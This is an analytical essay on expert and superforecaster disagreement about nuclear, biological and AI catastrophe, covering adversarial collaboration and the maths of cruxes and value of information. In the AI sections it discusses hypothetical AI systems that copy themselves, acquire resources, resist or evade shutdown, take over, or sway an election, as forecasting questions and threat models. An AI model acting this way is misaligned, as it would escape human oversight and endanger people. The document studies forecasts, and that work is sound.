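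The institute gathered these forecasts by survey, so they don't measure convergence either, but they do show how much the experts expected evidence to change their forecasts. Going from 0.3% to 1.5% multiplies the odds by about five, which in log-odds is roughly the gap between the nuclear experts and the superforecasters. Forecasters who barely respond to an opponent's number may still be quite willing to revise their own after seeing a test result.

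### A second survey, with two causes mixed together

A follow-up study of biological risk asked the same people twice. In mid-2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* They asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. That spread, 5.3 in log-odds, is nearly as large as the gap between the two camps in the 2023 AI study.

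The trial's results surprised most of the forecasters. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with access to language models to complete three core tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference between the two groups of novices wasn't statistically significant. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%, while superforecasters gave 16% and 8%. These differences between forecasters could be due to chance. Still, a panel that deferred to the virologists would have moved further from the actual figures.

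Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of their estimates spanned a notably narrower range.

This is the clearest sign of convergence in these nuclear and biological studies, but the design can't show what caused it. The forecasters learned a surprising fact and saw the group's numbers at the same time, and Parry and colleagues credit both. The fact alone could have narrowed the range if the forecasters with the highest estimates had also expected the most from language models. Forecasters could also have narrowed it by moving toward the group's average, even without the trial result.

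A randomized follow-up could have separated the effect of the trial results from the effect of seeing other people's forecasts by showing half the forecasters only the results and the other half both the results and everyone's forecasts. Researchers may be able to partly separate the two effects using the existing data. Active Site had wanted forecasters to state in advance how various results would change their estimates of biological risk. Where those answers cover something close to the actual result, researchers could compare each person's planned revision with the one they made. Any extra movement toward the median would roughly measure the effect of seeing other people's forecasts.

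### Shared history or shared anchors

Some results fit the common assumption that nuclear risk is less contentious than AI risk because forecasters have decades of history to go on. In the XPT, nuclear experts gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the population by a tenth or more by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%. That gap is 0.74 in log-odds, compared with 1.84 for an AI catastrophe.

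But the XPT's nuclear figure came from only 12 experts. The 2024 survey had 110, and their median was five times the superforecasters', a gap of 1.65 in log-odds. The two studies used different thresholds and deadlines, so this doesn't prove that the smaller sample was misleading, but it makes the contrast between nuclear and AI risk less secure than the XPT suggests. The nuclear experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates spanning 3.1 in log-odds, almost twice the gap between the two groups' medians.

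Participants disagreed even though they were looking at the same history. Those with low forecasts pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while those with high forecasts pointed to current conflicts and weakening arms control. They also disagreed about how new events would change the risk. About half of the experts said that an accidental detonation would raise their estimate of a later catastrophe, but roughly 15% of participants said it would lower theirs, because it might frighten governments into acting. The expected ideological differences did not explain the gap between the groups either. Experts and superforecasters held similar views on whether nuclear deterrence is fragile, yet their median forecasts were 5% and 1% respectively.

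Agreement among nuclear specialists may reflect shared anchors, meaning figures or assumptions that many people start from without working them out separately. Of the 77 respondents who answered Lugar's question about the spread of nuclear weapons, 60 expected between two and five new nuclear-armed countries within ten years. Over twenty years, the median forecast was six, and only three of 63 respondents expected fewer than two. North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, was the only new nuclear-armed country in either period, so almost all the respondents overestimated the spread. They had long experience and access to the same history, and they came close to consensus without having to argue about it.

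Estimates can also agree by accident. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear attack worst case reality* notes that Harvard researcher Matthew Bunn's model gave a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years, "identical to the average estimate" in Lugar's survey. But Lugar's question also covered attacks by governments, so the two figures describe different events and don't confirm each other. The same article cites physicist Richard Garwin's estimate of a 20% chance per year of a nuclear explosion involving American and European cities, which compounds to 89% over a decade. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras also found that analysts' estimates of nuclear risk differ widely.

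A 1997 survey that Williams and colleagues cite offers similar evidence. In it, 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29% for the use of nuclear weapons in combat within fifty years, and 23 non-experts gave 30%. The samples are tiny, but the medians would probably differ more if the experts had based their estimates on specialist knowledge of the historical record.

History may still influence forecasts of nuclear risk. Eighty years without a nuclear war must rule out some very high annual probabilities, and AI forecasters have no comparable record. But that record doesn't distinguish between a 1% and a 5% probability by 2045, so forecasters can easily fall back on a figure they have heard before. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen forecasters different earlier survey results, such as Lugar's 20% or the superforecasters' 1%, before asking for an estimate. If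 the estimates varied with the figure each person saw, much of the apparent agreement on nuclear risk would come from repeating earlier figures, and if they didn't, the case for shared knowledge would be stronger.

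## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk. In this method, opponents have to address each other's reasons, whereas members of a Delphi panel can converge without hearing any arguments. Psychologists had used adversarial collaboration for decades by then and had seldom changed each other's minds.

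### The method's record in psychology

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalled first trying it in the 1980s with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect they had studied together. Kahneman would design an experiment he thought Treisman couldn't explain, and she would agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he predicted, she would find a way to reconcile it with her view within minutes. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory. Kahneman joked that an unwelcome result gives people an extra 15 IQ points.

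He thought this happened because people reason forward before an experiment and backward after it. Beforehand, a theorist can't easily see which extra assumption would make the theory fit a surprising result, so he takes the simplest course and concedes that the result would count against the theory. Once the result is known, that assumption is much easier to find, so people go back on their commitments in good faith.

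Kahneman later worked with Ralph Hertwig, a critic of his research on errors in probability judgment. According to *Adversarial Collaboration*, a page on the Alignment Forum, Hertwig thought some of the apparent errors arose because participants took "and" to mean something closer to "or". The psychologist Barbara Mellers served as a neutral arbiter. The three published a protocol that makes the arbiter responsible for keeping records. It also requires both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and lets each propose another experiment after seeing the results.

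In slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022), the psychologist Cory Clark says adversarial collaborations now require opponents to design fair methods together, commit to conditions that would falsify their claims, and publish whatever they find.

All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations had messy results, and both sides made wrong predictions. He came to think this was a good outcome, because each side pushes for the experiments most likely to embarrass the other. A later dispute about whether happiness stops rising at high incomes had a clearer result. According to DT Next's *Leading by example*, both sides were partly right, and happiness does keep rising with income for most people.

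*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports similar experiences among the 29 scholars it surveyed. About a third described some updating, but none thought the results had favored their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had moved too little. Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Clark, who ran the survey, knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. One experienced arbiter had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but added that the results so far hadn't warranted it. That is a fair defense, but two opponents can't both be right that the results favored their own side. Even so, 27 of the 29 scholars said they would take part in another adversarial collaboration.

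Adversarial collaboration has been better at clarifying disputes than at settling them. For *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2025), Bowes worked with Clark, Tetlock and other psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives or people at both political extremes are more rigid in their beliefs. According to PsyPost's *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers*, they first reviewed dozens of measures of rigidity and unanimously chose to measure how much people change their belief in a statement after seeing evidence for it. In two studies with 6,181 people, they found that general and social conservatism were only weakly associated with rigidity, and they subtitled the paper "The answer depends on the question". More recently, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a collaboration between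 scientists who disagreed about how readily people notice members of a minority.

### Eight weeks of argument

The organizers chose participants on both sides for their views. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and who had stood out there for careful reasoning and a collaborative manner. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organizers expected each of them to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, but three gave 10% or less, and the lowest estimate was 4%.

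The skeptics' preparation included *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky that presents much of the case for concern. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, recommended further reading. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent preparation in the skeptical arguments for the concerned group.

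Most of the debate took place on a private online forum between April 1 and May 31, 2023. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in the few times an exchange turned combative. Opponents also held calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator.

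The organizers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks and paid them hourly for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most anyone could be paid for, while the median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24. The extra reading and question sessions explain part of the difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

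All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this strictly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One skeptic calculated that the definition's limit for world output, $1 trillion a year, was more than 99% below today's level and implied the death of at least 85% of the population. A war that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

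A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post about the study thought this focus might be misleading. The commenter otherwise held views close to the concerned group's, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with those views could seem fairly unconcerned in this study while still expecting a disaster.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the study, published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. It is 17 pages long, while the main text of the 2024 report is about 80. Rose Hadshar is no longer an author, and Harrison Durland and Otto Kuusela have joined. The subtitle changed from "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration" to "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", which better suits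 a study whose participants barely converged.

### Who moved, and why

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Fifteen of the 22 participants deliberately changed their estimates, and another corrected a typing error. The table lists the fifteen, with the reasons they gave in an appendix to the 2024 report.

| Group | Before | After | Reason given |
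|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | AI might take over without humans dying out |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | Growing public and political attention to the risk |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | The record of modern humans wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected |
| Concerned | 21% | 18% | Regulation in the EU and US now seemed likely |
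| Concerned | 4% | 2.4% | None |
| Skeptic | 3% | 2% | Raised after discussion, then lowered because regulation might stall the technology |
| Skeptic | 1.5% | 1% | Consistency with answers to another question |
| Skeptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | The transition to AI control could be dangerous, and AI might not care about people |
| Skeptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | Had been hedging upward |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | Uncertainty about where AI development will lead |
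| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | Rereading the definition, and AI developers' own fears |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | None for the fall; later doubled it because most people were higher |
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 0.07% | 77 years is a long time |
| Skeptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | Expected to revise upward later |

Fifteen out of 22 is a much larger share than the one-third of scholars who reported updating after scientific collaborations. But numerical forecasts also record changes too small to call a change of mind, such as from 0.05% to 0.07%.

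None of the concerned participants raised their estimates. The three who credited policy responses to AI account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's estimates fell in total. One of the three moved from 25% to 20% after seeing how seriously others had begun to take the risk. The group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and it would have stayed at 25% if that person had not moved. By the participants' own account, then, the skeptics' arguments did not cause the fall in the median.

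The only concerned participant who explicitly credited discussions in the study with changing their forecast lowered it from 65% to 55%. After these discussions, this person thought it more likely that AI would take over and leave some humans alive, perhaps to trade them with distant aliens. The new forecast was closer to the skeptics', but the person had not become noticeably more hopeful about keeping control of AI.

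The skeptics' median also rose because of a single person, whose forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%. This participant had become less certain how AI would develop over 77 years, and thought people might come to depend on it too much to regulate it. Larger changes by other skeptics, including a rise from 0.4% to 1.1%, did not affect the median.

One skeptic started with a forecast of one in 100 million. On a call, this person guessed that there was a 50% chance of events in the next seven years changing the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be an increase. But nobody should expect to revise a forecast upward on average, so it seemed obvious to the skeptic that the forecast was already too low. The skeptic multiplied it by ten, and later did so again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

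Comparing only the initial and final forecasts can also hide the effect of an argument. The skeptic who began at 3% became more worried, moving toward the concerned group, after a discussion of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. After the project formally ended, the same person decided that regulation would probably make the technology stagnate, and finished at 2%.

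These reasons are self-reports, and Kahneman would distrust them. He thought people mostly believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion. The study also gives some grounds for doubt. The participant who went from 21% to 18% credited "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which eight weeks of debate may well have prompted. Many concerned participants had said that particular policies would hardly change their forecasts, but a few of them then made substantial changes because of policy news. Like Kahneman and Treisman, they seem to have been bad at predicting how they would react to a development.

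### Whether the two sides understood each other

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results suspected that the two sides had never properly absorbed each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing it alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to take it in. If so, people who came to understand the other side's arguments should have moved their forecasts toward that side's.

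To test this, the organizers ended the 2023 study with a survey that asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared each group's own arguments with its opponents' summary of them.

Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the skeptics' arguments into six themes. The concerned group's summary of those arguments covered four: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the case for alarm is mostly theoretical, and people can probably control dangerous technology. The summary had no heading for the skeptics' doubt that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, or for their view that 2100 is too soon.

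The skeptics did slightly better, covering five of the concerned group's six themes. They knew that the other side thought base rates were unhelpful for unprecedented technology, progress was fast, alignment was difficult, instrumental convergence was likely and AI developers were under pressure to be careless. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that they had missed the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission is important because this argument reverses one of the skeptics' favorites. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who gave it in the survey, so it may not have been prominent in the debate.

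The skeptics also attributed to the concerned side the argument that people should guard against a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely, which the concerned side's own members used much less. This argument supports taking precautions but isn't evidence that the outcome is likely, so someone who puts the probability at 0.1% can accept it completely without changing their forecast.

The organizers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether the other group had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. These ratings are weak evidence of understanding, since people can enjoy talking to someone who misunderstands them. Some participants commented that their opponents had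 misunderstood their arguments or got basic facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and main discussion, but "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they accept that some participants may still have misunderstood each other, and that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach than the ability to summarize.

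That second possibility is a serious objection. A student can list the main arguments for a religion without understanding why an intelligent person would believe it. The skeptics may have known that the concerned group expected instrumental convergence but not understood why it seemed so likely to them. The concerned participants may likewise have written "killing everyone is hard" without thinking through what it would take to reach people on remote islands.

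The organizers also judged how well the summaries matched themselves. In a harder test, they would mix genuine arguments with opponents' imitations, remove the names, and ask each group to pick out its own. At least one skeptic, whom the report calls Blake, might have done well at imitating the other side. Writing as a concerned participant, Blake complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". The organizers could also have people predict how an opponent would answer a question that hadn't come up in the debate. Someone who understood the opponent's reasoning should do better at this than someone who had only memorized a list of arguments.

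One forum thread suggests that people could understand an argument and still reject it. Blake asked why an immortal AI that wanted humans gone would hurry to kill them all within a century. A moderator replied that humans might build a rival, and that because the universe is expanding, an AI trying to gain as many resources as possible loses some every year it waits. Another skeptic, Flint, answered that the AI should then ignore Earth and leave quickly, because nearly all the resources are elsewhere. Blake accepted that such a scenario was possible but doubted that a superintelligent being would care so single-mindedly about resources. Neither skeptic seems to have misunderstood the argument, though it is a little odd that a moderator made it.

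### What 22 hand-picked people can show

The unequal hours weaken the test more for the concerned participants than for the skeptics. After eighty hours on a single disagreement, the typical skeptic is unlikely to have stayed near 0.1% for lack of exposure to the case for concern. The concerned participants had less than half as much time and no special reading, so some of them may never have seen the best case for skepticism.

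Open Philanthropy's role could also have biased the study. Besides paying for it, the funder recommended or approved concerned participants, suggested the skeptics' reading and supplied one of the experts who answered their questions. Most of this should have helped the concerned side make its case, so it can't easily explain why the skeptics barely changed their forecasts. If anything, it makes their resistance more informative, because the organizers can't be accused of inviting weak advocates. But the funder's role also means that the concerned group came largely from one network. AI researchers who worry about the risk for other reasons might have argued differently and changed their minds more easily.

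The lack of a comparison group matters a good deal because half the concerned participants who changed their forecasts attributed the change to the news. The 22 participants were too few to split, but the organizers could have asked other superforecasters and AI safety researchers to forecast once in April and again in June, which would have taken them a few minutes each.

People disagree most about how to interpret the result given that the skeptics were chosen for their skepticism. In a comment on the institute's Effective Altruism Forum post, a superforecaster who had taken part only in the 2022 tournament argued that the result reflects badly on the case for alarm, because supporters of a complicated argument should trust it less if careful people spend many hours on it and still find it weak. A participant in the 2023 study replied that failing to convince randomly selected superforecasters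 is very different from failing to convince people chosen because they disagreed. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics thought their resistance was still informative, since they could have started with low estimates and raised them by a few points as they found holes in their early thinking.

The first commenter replied that the 2022 superforecasters had not been chosen for skepticism and had not become more worried either. This is a good reply, but it combines two studies with different weaknesses. The 2022 study had a broad group of superforecasters, but they discussed many risks at once in a slow written exchange. The 2023 debate was much more intensive, but the superforecasters who took part had already settled on a low probability. In neither study did superforecasters who started at 1% or 2%, and so had much more room to move in either direction, spend 80 hours arguing about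 AI.

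## The search for shared cruxes

Eight weeks of argument in the 2023 study of AI risk persuaded hardly anyone. The organizers had also given both camps the more modest task of looking for future events that would change their minds. Two people who agree on such an event can wait to see whether it happens, so neither has to win the argument.

### Cruxes and red flags

A crux is a question whose answer someone expects to change their estimate of the main question. The idea draws heavily on "double crux", a conversation method in which two people who disagree look for a more basic question that would change both their minds. For example, one friend wants to buy a house by a river and the other thinks it a mistake. If the first would change their mind on learning that the house floods, and the second on learning that it doesn't, then whether it floods is a double crux. Reber, Reber and colleagues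 (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, credit the idea of a crux to Sabien (2017).

In conversations about AI, people sometimes use "crux" for any event that would alarm them greatly, however unlikely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues call this a red flag. One of their examples was a pair of escalating disasters before 2030. In the first, AI would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and within three years a second would kill 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. The median skeptic would have raised their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened, but gave it only a 0.25% chance. Someone with those figures will almost certainly reach 2030 with practically the same estimate. A strong crux needs two reasonably likely answers that lead to clearly different estimates.

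### Putting a number on a crux

Call the main question U and the crux C. Each participant gave a current probability of catastrophe, P(U), a probability that the crux would resolve "yes", P(C), and a probability of catastrophe if it did, P(U|C). The organizers worked out the probability of catastrophe after a "no" themselves, using the rule that a person's possible future estimates average out to the current one:

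P(U|¬C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / (1 − P(C))

The organizers dropped 13 of the 647 sets of answers. Six still contained inconsistent figures after the organizers had asked for corrections, and the other seven implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which the organizers took to be a mistake.

The next step is to measure how far apart two estimates a and b are:

d(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

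This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Forecasters sometimes receive a log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If a is the right probability, d(a, b) is how much higher a forecaster should expect to score by answering a instead of b.

The value of information (VOI) is the average distance a person expects to move:

VOI = P(C) × d(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × d(P(U|¬C), P(U))

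Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that a crux resolves yes at 35%. If a yes would raise the forecast to 28% and a no would lower it to 15.7%, the crux's value of information (VOI) is about 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms as the published figures do.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a log scale because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Squaring the changes in percentage points would have made the second count 900 times as much as the first. With KL divergence, it still counts nearly nine times as much. The smaller change counts for more only after they divide each value of information (VOI) by the largest value that person could have. A question would reach this maximum if its answer settled whether the catastrophe will happen. The maximum is about 0.24 for someone at 25% but only 0.0034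 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure of the answer. As a share of the maximum, going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about six times as much as going from 15% to 18%.

The same calculation distinguishes cruxes from red flags. A skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and gives the median answers on the escalating disasters could expect learning whether they happened to reduce their uncertainty by about 0.7%. A question with a 20% chance of merely tripling the same person's estimate would reduce that uncertainty by nearly 5%.

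### When an answer brings two people together

A question can be very informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between them. Rosenberg and colleagues define the disagreement as what each person would gain in log score by switching to the other's estimate, if the other is right:

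D(a, b) = d(a, b) + d(b, a)

This simplifies to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. The VOD is the present disagreement minus the disagreement to expect once the answer is in:

VOD = D(now) − [c × D(if yes) + (1 − c) × D(if no)]

The two people usually disagree about how likely a yes answer is, so c combines their estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and a question with a negative VOD is a divergent crux.

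In an ideal case from the 2024 report, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and lower them to below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

Alice and Bob agree about what the growth would mean but disagree about how likely it is. If they gave it the same probability, they couldn't expect the answer to bring them closer. Each person's possible future estimates average out to their current one, so the differences between Alice's and Bob's estimates would average out to their current difference, and the average size of the gap can't be smaller than that. The same holds for D because it is jointly convex. A convergent crux therefore has to be a question to which the two people assign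 different probabilities.

### Blake and Yael

The most promising crux in the study was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this crux with the pair of opponents who had the median result, Blake from the skeptics and Yael from the concerned group.

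| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe, now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | | 22.7 | 30.28 | 19.2 |

Blake's odds on a yes are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, 0.285, which is a probability of 22.17%. Weighting the two possible gaps by this figure gives

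0.2217 × 30.28 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.66

The gap should therefore shrink by about 1.04 points, or 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues instead give an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. They seem to have mixed two scales. Their appendix defines disagreement by KL divergence, and a footnote confirms that they used it in place of the absolute difference between forecasts. The reduction on that scale is 5.35%, and they appear to have applied that percentage to the 22.7-point gap. The error is small, and the figure in their abstract, about one percentage point, is right either way.

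| Measure of the gap | Now | Expected in 2030 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 22.7 | 21.66 | 4.6% |
| Log-odds | 5.00 | 4.91 | 1.7% |
| D, in natural logarithms | 1.135 | 1.074 | 5.35% |

On the log-odds scale, the best crux in the study would close less than 2% of the distance between Blake and Yael.

The question is also barely a crux for Blake, whose estimate would move by at most 0.02 points. Yael could expect the answer to remove about 1.4% of their own uncertainty, and Blake about 0.01%. A yes would move their estimates further apart, while a no would bring them closer because years without such a finding would reassure Yael.

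Whether the gap should be expected to narrow depends on whose probability of a yes is used. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, 8% smaller than the current 22.7, but with Yael's 31.5% it doesn't change. Yael therefore has no reason to expect the question to bring them together, except to the extent that Blake may be right about what evaluators will find.

### What the participants found

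The organizers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the organizers picked about eleven of the best and turned them into forecasting questions. In all, 33 questions received "flash" forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four received in-depth forecasts of about an hour. One of the four was about growth by 2070, and all the other questions resolved around 2030.

The table gives results for some of the most informative questions. The middle columns show how much of the maximum VOI each question captured for the median member of each group. The last column shows the expected change in disagreement, measured by D, for the median pair of opponents.

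| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% smaller |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% smaller |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% smaller |
| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% | No change |
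| World output grows 15% in a year by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | 5.34% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | 10.33% larger |

The two sides found different questions most informative. Four of the concerned group's top five were about alignment or the abilities of misaligned AI, while the skeptics gave more weight to questions about lethal technologies and actual misbehavior, such as an AI swinging an election. Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people who reason like its own members would change their minds. The median member of each group found six questions uninformative, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing before companies released AI systems.

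The crux expected to widen disagreement most was whether alignment researchers would change their minds. Riley, a concerned participant, put the probability of catastrophe at 30%. Riley gave the change a 20% chance, and would fall to 15% if it happened and rise to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, a skeptic at one in a billion, gave it a 1% chance and wouldn't have moved in either case. Pooling their estimates gives the change just under a 5% chance, so the most likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and Claire's estimate stays the same. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 33.1 points, which again seems to be a log-scale percentage applied to points. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives about 32.9. A skeptic later corrected a figure identical to Claire's as a typing error, but using the corrected value of one in a million would hardly change the result.

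The skeptics thought most of the events were less likely than the concerned group did, which explains much of the ranking. Their median probability was lower on 30 of the 37 questions and higher on only four. If the skeptics are right, many alarming events won't happen, which should reassure the concerned group. But that group should also become more worried as many reassuring events, such as a breakthrough in alignment or a pause in AI development, fail to happen. Questions about bad news therefore tended to be convergent and questions about good news divergent, largely because of how the concerned group would react if the events didn't happen.

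The skeptics might learn much more than they expect. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the value of information (VOI) of the evaluators' question for the skeptics, using the concerned group's probabilities of a yes, and the median rose about 120-fold. Kim, a skeptic who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.02%, would have raised it to 5% after a yes but thought a yes had only a 0.1% chance.

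### Whether they missed a better crux

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that questions resolving by 2030 explain little of the disagreement. They add that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. That inference is too hasty, since Alice and Bob, in their own example, differ fortyfold and have a nearly perfect crux. Two people can agree entirely on what an event would imply about the risk and still give very different forecasts because they disagree about whether the event will happen.

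The deadline is a stronger explanation, because seven years of evidence can reveal only so much about the next 77. The question about growth by 2070 supports this in part, since it was easily the most informative for the concerned group. Every concerned participant gave such growth at least a 15% chance, while no skeptic went above 11.2%. But participants disagreed about how it would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference.

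The concerned group was split as well. Vincent would have put the probability of catastrophe at 60% after such growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that AI powerful enough to transform the economy would be powerful enough to cause a disaster. Stella would have put it at 1% after such growth and 19.8% without it, because the question excluded production by AI outside human control, so a yes would mean that people had learned to control very capable systems. The later deadline made the question more informative, but the question still wasn't a shared crux.

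The organizers also did not ask forecasters what they would believe if several of these events happened together. Five modest surprises in the same direction might move a skeptic a long way. If every crux removed 5.35% of the remaining disagreement, it would take 13 of them to halve it. That estimate is optimistic, because most of the questions were weaker than the best one and many of them overlap. An AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown probably also makes other alarming events more likely, so seeing a second one would change forecasts less. But a combination can matter more than its parts. Someone might be unconcerned by an AI that can resist shutdown but doesn't try, or by one that tries but fails, and still be alarmed by one that succeeds. Without forecasts for combinations of events, we can't tell which effect is larger.

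Wording is also a serious problem because two people may picture different events when they read the same question, a point Rosenberg and colleagues credit to Alex Lawsen. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine something that only technically counts. They would give different conditional forecasts even if they would react identically to the same event. James, a skeptic, objected that the evaluators' question could resolve as "Yes, but only barely". To meet the shutdown condition, an AI might only have to rent servers from several companies, or it might have to break into secure data centers. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, yet two questions about it scored zero, apparently because participants thought the required demonstrations would be too easy or too hard to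 judge.

The skeptics' low starting probabilities keep their absolute VOI tiny, but they don't fully explain why the skeptics' questions captured so little of the maximum VOI. Someone at 0.1% can consistently expect at most a 10% chance of rising to 1%, and a question that gave them that chance would capture about 29% of the maximum. The skeptics' best question had a median of 1.15%, so there was a lot of room for a better crux even at such low probabilities.

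Individuals did somewhat better than their groups. The median skeptic's own best question captured 9.5% of the maximum, and the median concerned participant's captured 5.3%. These figures probably overstate the questions' value, because the highest of more than thirty hasty scores will often be high partly by chance.

The scores based on ten-minute forecasts are doubtful. In those forecasts, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe after the escalating disasters was 37%, well above their starting point. After an hour's thought it was 17%, below their starting point. In another ten-minute question, the skeptics gave a 15% chance that the United States would have at least four of twelve proposed AI policies in place by 2030. In the in-depth version, they gave 50% to a harder condition, that five policies would be formally implemented. The quick version was among the most divergent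 cruxes in the study, but the in-depth version made almost no difference to the gap between the groups.

Conditional forecasts are hard to interpret, even when people think them through. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a forecast of a bad economy if the Democrats win an election doesn't show that they would harm it, because a bad economy may be the reason they win. Similarly, a forecaster might be more worried after new AI regulation because governments would probably pass it only if something had gone wrong. Such events can still be cruxes, since a crux only has to change someone's estimate, but two people can disagree about a crux because they imagine different causes of the event.

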